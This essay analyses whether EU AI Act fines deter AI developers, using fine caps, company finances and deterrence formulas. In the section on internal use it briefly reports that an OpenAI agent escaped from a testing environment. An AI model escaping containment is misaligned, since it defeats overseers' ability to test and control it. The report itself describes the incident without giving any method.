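European businesses have already lost access to AI models suddenly. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic was supposed to serve only US citizens but had no way of checking who was one, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic Reveals a New Risk for AI Investors*, an investor newsletter, which puts the shutdown at about 19 days. The US later lifted the restrictions.

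A committee of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about Mythos the following month. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic’s EU Hearing Exposes a New AI Risk* argues that the most important issue at the hearing was whether Europe could come to depend on AI that a foreign government can remove with little warning. The Commission would cause the same disruption if it withdrew a widely used model. Hospitals, banks and software firms that had done nothing wrong would lose a tool they rely on, and a court would weigh their losses when judging whether the withdrawal was proportionate.

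The Commission could reduce the harm a withdrawal does to customers by giving them a few months' notice, unless the danger was immediate. A withdrawal would also be easier to justify where customers could switch to a comparable model. Providers have the most to fear in these cases, because customers who can switch easily may not return. A missing training-data summary would rarely justify a withdrawal, even if the company kept refusing to publish one, because the Commission can fine the company without hurting the model's users.

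The power to order a withdrawal is weak once an open-weight model has been released. The Commission could ask Meta or DeepSeek to stop offering a download, but neither it nor the developer could disable the copies people already had. A developer that gives its model away would also lose few direct sales. The Commission would have to act before release, when it has the least evidence of harm, so interim measures matter most for these models.

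A withdrawal order does little about models that a company uses only internally. Even where internal use counts as placing a model on the market, withdrawing the model would not necessarily stop the company from running it. The Commission would instead have to ask for safeguards after an evaluation. Bot Mutiny recounts that in one of the break-ins of summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment. Withdrawing the model from European customers would not have prevented the escape.

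### When companies withhold their own products

Companies can also threaten to withhold their products from the EU. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the future AI Act, but he took this back within days. Apple went further in June 2024, announcing that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from EU users because of the Digital Markets Act. It brought them to European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It cited an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, and its main concern was privacy law.

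All three cases came before the AI Act's model rules applied, so they are weak evidence of the effect of its fines. But they show that companies will accept a delay in Europe, at least for some products. A threat to leave for good is less believable. A company with a fifth of its sales in the EU would not give them up to avoid writing a seven-page summary, but it might delay a launch to avoid months of extra testing.

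Some delays are an intended result of the rules. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* points out that companies that have signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market, and may release it only if they judge the risk acceptable. A company that delays a release to meet these requirements is complying with the Code, but it could announce the delay in the same words as a company that wants to put pressure on Brussels.

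Withholding a model also weakens the Commission's position by limiting what it can inspect. CMS questions whether the EU had any authority over Mythos while the model was not on the EU market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that Anthropic did not agree to share the model with the Commission until June 2026. A criminal elsewhere could use such a model to attack a European hospital even if no European could buy it, and the Commission might have no right to test it.

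A delay can also shift political pressure onto the Commission, because European firms that want the newest model may blame it for the delay, particularly if their American competitors already have the model. But the company loses sales while it waits, and the pressure fades if a competitor launches an equally good model in Europe on time.

### Investors, customers and lawsuits

The Commission has not yet found that any provider broke the Act's rules for AI models, so nobody has measured what such a finding costs. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's disputes with the US government, which it had to describe to investors before it sold shares to the public in 2026.

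Anthropic spent about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus on risks (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). One is "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Another is that tighter rules in Western countries could help competitors in less regulated regions (CTB with Zhou Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*). These warnings show that Anthropic considered regulation a business risk, but not how large a risk. Companies list nearly every danger they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding one. Money set aside for a particular AI Act fine would be much better evidence.

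An adverse finding about safety could embarrass Anthropic more than most companies. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A decision that Anthropic had neglected a risk assessment would contradict what the company tells investors and customers about itself.

Customers could react quickly. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to 龙, and two of them each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025. The prospectus warns that the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which designated it a security risk, could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. After the June shutdown, commentators in Fortune (2026) wrote that foreign customers might switch suppliers and that billions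 in revenue were at risk.

Those predictions have not shown up in Anthropic's total sales. Its revenue was higher in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, although the Pentagon dispute had begun in February and the shutdown in June. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute and the shutdown, and customers could still use other Claude models during the shutdown. But when demand grows this fast, a dispute with a government does not seem to drive away many customers. A finding that a model was unsafe might hurt sales more, because it would concern the product itself.

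Lawsuits could add to the cost. The AI Act is on the list of EU laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions, although it does not itself give people a right to damages. In competition law, national courts must accept the Commission's finding of a breach, so claimants don't have to prove it again. The AI Act has no such rule, though a court would still take a detailed Commission decision seriously.

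Claimants can sue without waiting for a Commission decision. Bot Mutiny's list of incidents with OpenAI's agents already includes a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face. A decision would probably help copyright holders most, because they often cannot prove what a company trained on. If the Commission found that a company had ignored publishers' notices, copyright holders could use that finding in their own cases, where the 3% cap on fines does not limit damages.

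## Whether the expected fine exceeds the gain from a breach

A company that weighs a breach purely in financial terms starts from the largest fine it could face. The table compares this maximum fine with each company's profit or loss and its capital spending. The maximum is calculated from turnover in 2025, the year that would most naturally count for a fine decided in 2026.

| Company | Turnover, 2025 | Cap | Profit or loss, 2025 | Cap as a share of profit or loss | Capital spending, 2025 | Cap as a share of capital spending |
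|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion | $392 million | Loss of $21 billion | 1.9% | No figure | – |
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $138 million | Operating loss of $8.1 billion | 1.7% | $7.3 billion (compute and infrastructure) | 1.9% |
| Alphabet | $403 billion | $12.1 billion | Profit of $132 billion | 9% | $91 billion | 13% |
| Meta | $201 billion | $6.0 billion | Profit of $60 billion | 10% | $72 billion | 8% |
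| SpaceX (xAI) | $18.7 billion | $560 million | Loss of $4.9 billion | 11% | $20.7 billion | 2.7% |
| Mistral | Below €500 million | €15 million | No figure | – | No figure | – |

OpenAI's revenue and loss come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from a Reuters report on its draft prospectus, as relayed in Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). SpaceX's come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which drew on the company's own filing, and Alphabet's and Meta's come from their annual results. Anthropic's net loss of $42 billion was far larger than its operating loss, but about $34 billion of it was an accounting charge, so the operating loss is the fairer comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, which makes their capital spending hard to compare with Alphabet's. For Anthropic,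 the table uses spending on compute and infrastructure.

Mistral is the only company here whose fine is capped at the fixed amount of €15 million. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, its annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) rose from $20 million to just over $400 million within a year, so its turnover for 2025 must have been below €500 million. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) puts its 2026 revenue target at €1 billion. Reaching that target would raise the cap to €30 million.

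For SpaceX, the cap depends on whether the turnover of the whole group counts or only that of its AI segment, which came from xAI. The segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 (Via Satellite, *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials*, 2026). A cap based on that revenue alone would be $96 million, about a sixth of the cap on the group. The gap is closing, because the segment brought in $7.6 billion of the group's $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). Part of the segment's revenue was rent that two competitors, Anthropic and Google, paid for computing capacity, which also raises SpaceX's cap.

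The maximum fine would equal about a tenth of a year's profit at Alphabet or Meta, enough for their boards to take it seriously. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it would equal about a week of their 2025 losses, which their investors were already covering.

The caps for a fine decided in 2027 will be much higher. OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second (张, 2026, *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*). It then grew by about half in the third quarter and levelled off at an annualised $50 billion, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). That suggests a turnover of roughly $35 billion for 2026 and a cap of about $1 billion. Anthropic is heading for about $50 billion and a cap of $1.5 billion. Both companies will therefore be about the size of Tarn, the imaginary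 company with a turnover of €40 billion, when the Commission might first fine them.

### What economists expect of a fine

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that offenders weigh risks and rewards as people do in any other decision. If Y is what the offender has when the offence succeeds, F the punishment in money, p the chance of punishment and U the value the offender places on a sum of money, then the offence is worth

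p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

An offender who cares only about the average outcome breaks the rule when the gain exceeds the expected fine, p × F. A risk-averse offender dislikes large losses more than in proportion to their size, so a smaller expected fine is enough to deter them.

In Becker's formula, the chance and the size of a punishment can substitute for each other. A 1% chance of a €1 billion fine costs a risk-neutral company as much as a 10% chance of a €100 million fine. Investigators cost money, while a bigger fine costs the public almost nothing, so an authority could in principle catch few offenders and fine them heavily. The AI Act's cap on fines limits how far the Commission can do this. If a breach is worth €120 million to Tarn, which has a cap of €1.2 billion, the chance of the maximum fine has to be at least 10% for the expected fine to match the gain.

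An authority can use Becker's approach to work out how to stop an offence. In *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2000) ask what the fine should be if the aim is to make companies account for the harm they cause. Their basic answer is the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If a breach does €50 million of harm and the authority punishes one in five breaches, the fine should be €250 million, so that offenders pay an average of €50 million per breach. A company that gains more than €50 million will still commit the breach, and in their framework that is the efficient result. Article 101 requires fines to be "dissuasive", which suggests that the EU's legislators wanted companies to comply rather than breach the rules and pay the fine.

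This formula fails if the offender cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a party with €10 million in assets will take too little care over an accident that could cost others €100 million, because it can lose only the €10 million. Frontier companies can easily pay any fine under the AI Act. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But a legal cap on fines has the same effect as limited assets, because it limits what a company can lose. Tarn's fine for negligence would be at most €1.2 billion, whether the negligence costs the public €2 billion or €200 billion.

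A fine can also increase the behaviour it penalises. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late, and the other four changed nothing. Lateness roughly doubled at the six centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see the fine as the price of a service.

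The day-care study involved parents rather than companies, and the staff could not raise the fine each time or exclude a family. Its finding matters for the AI Act only if companies comply partly out of a sense of obligation that a small fine could erode. The grace year gives some reason to doubt this, since none of the leading developers published a training-data summary in its first five months.

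### A formula for the expected fine

The expected fine is what a breach costs on average, in today's money:

E = p × f × 0.03 × R / (1 + r)^t

- p is the chance that the Commission fines the company for the breach.
- f is the share of the cap that the Commission imposes.
- R is the turnover on which the cap is calculated, so 0.03 × R is the cap for any company with more than €500 million in turnover.
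- r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company could earn on the money while it waits.
- t is the number of years between the breach and payment.

On Tarn's turnover of €40 billion, the cap is €1.2 billion, so a fine of a tenth of the cap (f = 0.1) would be €120 million. If the chance of a fine is one in five (p = 0.2), the expected fine is €24 million before discounting. Discounting at 10% a year (r = 0.1) for a delay of three years (t = 3) reduces it to about €18 million.

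Suppose Tarn can release its model a week earlier by cutting a required test short, and that the earlier release gains it 5% of a week's revenue. Its weekly revenue is about €769 million, so it gains about €38 million, which exceeds the expected fine by about €20 million. To deter the breach, the Commission would have to raise the chance of a fine from 20% to about 43%. If it set every fine at the cap, a chance of about 4% would be enough.

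All of these inputs are illustrative. The Commission has fined no model provider, so there is no record from which to estimate p under the AI Act. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the gain stays at €38 million.

| Change | Expected fine | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | €18 million | 43% |
| Chance of a fine rises to 50% | €45 million | 43% |
| Fine is 2% of the cap | €3.6 million | Over 100% |
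| Fine is 30% of the cap | €54 million | 14% |
| Fine is the full cap | €180 million | 4% |
| Payment after one year | €22 million | 35% |
| Payment after eight years | €11 million | 69% |
| Discount rate of 20% | €14 million | 55% |

The fine's share of the cap matters most, because it could plausibly vary by a factor of fifty. At 2% of the cap, about the level of the Commission's fines under the Digital Markets Act, Tarn would pay €24 million, or €18 million in today's money, and would still come out ahead even if the fine were certain. More investigators could not deter this breach unless the Commission also imposed larger fines. With a three-year delay, p × f, the probability of a fine multiplied by its share of the cap, has to exceed roughly 4.3%. A 43% chance of a fine at 10% of the cap would be about enough, as would a 14% chance of a fine at 30%.

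At a discount rate of 10%, cutting the wait for a fine from three years to one raises the present value of the expected fine by only a fifth, so delay matters fairly little. But the discount rate may be much higher for a company that is short of cash. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Such a company may consider a fine rather cheap if it can postpone paying until after its stock market listing.

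Growth in turnover, by contrast, can raise the expected fine. Suppose Tarn's turnover grows by 50% a year and the Commission bases the cap on the year before its decision. If the decision comes after three years, the cap is based on €90 billion instead of €40 billion, and the expected fine rises to about €41 million, slightly more than the gain from the breach. This holds only if the fine rises in proportion to the cap. If the Commission starts from the seriousness of the breach, as it did with X, a higher turnover mainly lowers f.

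The gain is at least as uncertain as the fine. If half of the extra revenue goes on computing power and other costs, Tarn gains only €19 million, and the original expected fine is almost as large. But if the early release wins customers who stay for a year, the gain is 5% of a year's revenue, or €2 billion, and Tarn would not be deterred even if it were certain to be fined the full cap. Whether a week's lead wins such customers depends on how close the rival models are, and Tarn can only guess at that.

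The formula also excludes everything other than the fine, including a withdrawal from the EU market, which could cost Tarn more than the cap.

### Three breaches compared

The inputs differ so much between breaches that a single conclusion about the fine would be misleading. The following figures apply the formula to Tarn at a 10% discount rate.

| Breach | Chance of a fine | Share of the cap | Delay | Expected fine | Cost of complying |
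|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training-data summary | 5% | 1% | 1 year | €0.5 million | Up to about €0.3 million, plus any added risk of lawsuits |
| Safety evaluation cut short | 10% | 10% | 3 years | €9 million | About €1.5 million, or €38 million more if testing delays the launch by a week |
| Model access refused | 80% | 20% | 1 year | €175 million | A few million euros, plus whatever the evaluators find |

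Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern AI systems, because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before lawmakers added the duties for models. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), prepared for that proposal, estimated that a provider of high-risk systems would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Such a system covers a company's whole process for developing and checking its products, so it probably takes more work than a summary of a few pages. €330,000 is therefore a generous upper estimate of the summary's cost.

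On those numbers the fine deters, even if Tarn faces only a one in twenty chance of a fine set at 1% of the cap. Avoiding that expected fine of about €545,000 would cost Tarn at most €330,000. The calculation changes if the summary discloses enough to invite lawsuits. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If publishing a full list of crawled websites raised Tarn's chance of a similar settlement by one percentage point, it would add about €13 million to Tarn's expected costs, more than the whole €12 million fine. The cheapest course is therefore to publish a summary without the list. Every provider had done this when the AI Accountability Lab assessed their summaries in August 2026, although the lab's finding fits other explanations too.

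The fine is a weaker deterrent for a small provider. Writing the summary costs Mistral about as much as it costs Tarn, but 1% of Mistral's maximum fine is €150,000, less than the highest estimate of what the summary costs to write. Mistral published a summary anyway. It sells itself to European businesses and governments as the local alternative to American AI, and would have trouble explaining to them why it had ignored European law.

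A safety evaluation's direct cost is small for a frontier company. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 automated tests of AI agents on nine models for about $40,000. Those tests measured ordinary abilities, such as coding and customer service. A proper search for dangerous capabilities needs specialists as well as computing time. Employing twenty specialists for a month, at a million dollars each per year, would add about €1.5 million.

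Skipping the evaluation itself would therefore save Tarn very little, and less than the expected fine of €9 million. Most of the cost comes from waiting for the result. If the evaluation can run alongside other work before the launch, complying costs little and the expected fine is more than enough to deter a breach. But if the final version of the model is ready, the launch is booked and the testers ask for another week, Tarn would gain about four times the expected fine by overruling them. The fine gives companies a reason to plan their tests early, but little reason to stop a launch when those tests turn up something unexpected, which is when the evaluation matters most to the public.

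A refusal of model access is the easiest of these breaches to punish. The Commission knows about it at once and needs no technical judgement to prove it. The assumed 80% chance of a fine may be too high, since the Commission prefers dialogue. But even a 10% chance would give an expected fine of about €22 million, several times the cost of setting up access.

Tarn would refuse only if it feared what the evaluators might find. Suppose it expects an evaluation to create a 50% chance of a fine of 30% of the cap three years later. That risk costs it about €135 million, which is less than the expected fine for refusing. Refusing doesn't remove the risk either, because the Commission can pursue the original breach with other evidence. A company in this position is better off agreeing to the evaluation and arguing for weeks about the technical terms, which carries hardly any risk of a fine.

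### The case that the fine deters

Christoph calls the fines "substantial penalties by any measure" and points out that Alphabet's maximum fine would exceed €9 billion. The best argument for this view holds even if the Commission imposes fines far below the maximum. If complying costs a few hundred thousand euros, as it does for most of the paperwork, even a small chance of a modest fine outweighs the money saved by not complying.

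However, some companies still lacked summaries in December 2026, four months after the fines became possible. Either they think the chance of a fine is below the few per cent that would be enough to deter them, or complying costs them more than staff time. Neither explanation supports the argument that the fines deter companies because complying costs little.

A second argument is that companies fear a fine more than its average cost would justify. Becker's formula allows for this, but risk aversion should matter little for a fine of €120 million on a company with €40 billion in revenue, particularly when its shareholders can spread their money over many companies. The argument is more plausible for a company that depends on new capital. Landymore notes that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in late 2026, and 张 reports that it hopes to go public at a valuation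 of more than $1 trillion. If the opening of formal proceedings lowered that valuation by 1%, OpenAI's owners would lose $10 billion, about 25 times the maximum fine based on its 2025 turnover.

Investors have shown no sign yet of reacting this way. The press reported in October that the EU was looking into Anthropic's incidents, and in November the company raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. But a request for information is much less serious than a finding of a breach, so this is not a strong test.

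Anthropic might also comply for reasons other than the expected fine. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. Such a board could lawfully delay a profitable launch. It could also decide that staying ahead of less careful rivals serves the public better, because the duty doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets.

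The argument from repeat dealings is the most persuasive of these. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 within one year, and it will face the same officials over each new model. A company caught misleading the AI Office once can expect more questions and less patience afterwards. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a general theory on this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), arguing that a regulator does best to start with persuasion and escalate step by step against companies that do not respond, so that most cases never reach a penalty. Christoph similarly expects the office's first decisions to shape for years how much providers spend on compliance.

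Ayres and Braithwaite's approach works only if companies believe that the regulator will use its most severe penalties when it has to. A company that has seen four months of letters and no formal proceedings may reasonably wonder whether it will. Repeat dealings also make the AI Office dependent on the companies. It will need their voluntary reports about the next model, and a large fine over the current one could make them less willing to provide those reports.

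### The case that it does not

Critics of the fines can point to the race between developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and can each move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and how strongly each wants the others to lose. It also grows when the teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that can see it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risk.

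The companies' revenue figures show how much a lead is worth. Landymore's sources say that OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue about 20% below what it had hoped for, and that insiders blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. On a result of $50 billion, that shortfall is $12.5 billion a year, or about $240 million a week. Two weeks of it exceed the maximum fine on OpenAI's 2025 turnover. Nolan reports that Anthropic gave up about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters through price cuts and discounts, more than four times the maximum fine on its own 2025 turnover. An expected fine of €18 million will not deter companies that accept costs of this size to stay competitive.

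Their spending commitments add to the pressure. According to Dina, Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, and Reuters found that about 80% of an earlier total of at least $518 billion was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use. A model brings in no revenue while it is in testing, but those payments continue. A lead over competitors may also become more valuable. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach the point, defined in its own safety policy, at which AI dramatically accelerates progress. If a model helps to build its successor, a company that launches or uses it a few weeks earlier gains more than a few weeks of sales.

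There are two good replies. First, OpenAI's disappointing revenue shows that a better model is worth a great deal, but skipping a test only brings the launch forward, and launching a week earlier is worth much less than having a model that is a generation better. Second, the race gives companies a reason to want the rules enforced. If every developer must complete the same evaluation, none falls behind by waiting, so a fine too small to deter one reckless company might still be enough for several that would all prefer to be careful. That depends on whether they trust the Commission to treat competitors alike, and it does not help against a competitor that launches in the United States first and in Europe later.

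The next objection is that fines are small enough in practice to be a cost of business, as the European Publishers Council said of Google. The formula supports this for fines like those under the Digital Markets Act, which would not deter Tarn from a breach that brought a one-week gain, even if the fines were certain. Gneezy and Rustichini's finding also suggests that a first fine of a few million euros could lead every provider to see fines as a low price for breaking the rules.

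Defenders of the Commission can answer that its fines grow with the duration of a breach, and that the first fines under any new law cover short periods. A second fine for the same conduct would presumably be higher, unlike a tariff. This argument is reasonable for continuing breaches, such as a missing summary, but weaker for a shortened safety test, where the breach ends once the model has launched and the company has done the missing tests. The company could shorten testing again for each new model, so the Commission would have to detect a pattern, and it is unlikely to detect even one case.

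The most fundamental objection is that a capped fine could be far smaller than the harm an AI model might do. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that ordinary damages cannot make developers take enough care, because a catastrophe could cause more harm than a company or its insurer could pay for, and might leave no court to hear the case. Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller accidents, based on the far worse outcome the developer risked.

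Suppose cutting an evaluation short creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs the public €1 trillion. The expected harm is €100 million. If the chance of punishment is one in five, the fine under Polinsky and Shavell's rule is €500 million, which is within Tarn's cap. If the chance of disaster is instead 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is €1 billion and the fine should be €5 billion, more than four times the cap. A younger company would reach its cap at a much lower expected harm. For Anthropic, whose cap here is based on 2025 turnover, that limit is about $28 million.

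The theory itself offers an answer to Weil's worry. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which they face for doing something it forbids. A price has to match the harm, but lawmakers can set a sanction without knowing the harm, because it only has to exceed the offender's gain. The Commission can fine Tarn for a poor evaluation before any disaster occurs, and Tarn gains €38 million from the breach whether the possible disaster would cost €1 billion or €1 trillion. If the expected fine reliably exceeded that gain, Tarn would do the test.

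This answer works as long as the rules specify exactly what the company must do, such as publish a summary or give evaluators access. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without specifying how much testing that takes, so Tarn decides how many weeks are enough. It will stop testing when another week would cost more than it is likely to save in fines. If the authority cannot say how much testing is required, the fine is again just a price for testing too little, and for the worst risks the cap keeps that price far below the harm.
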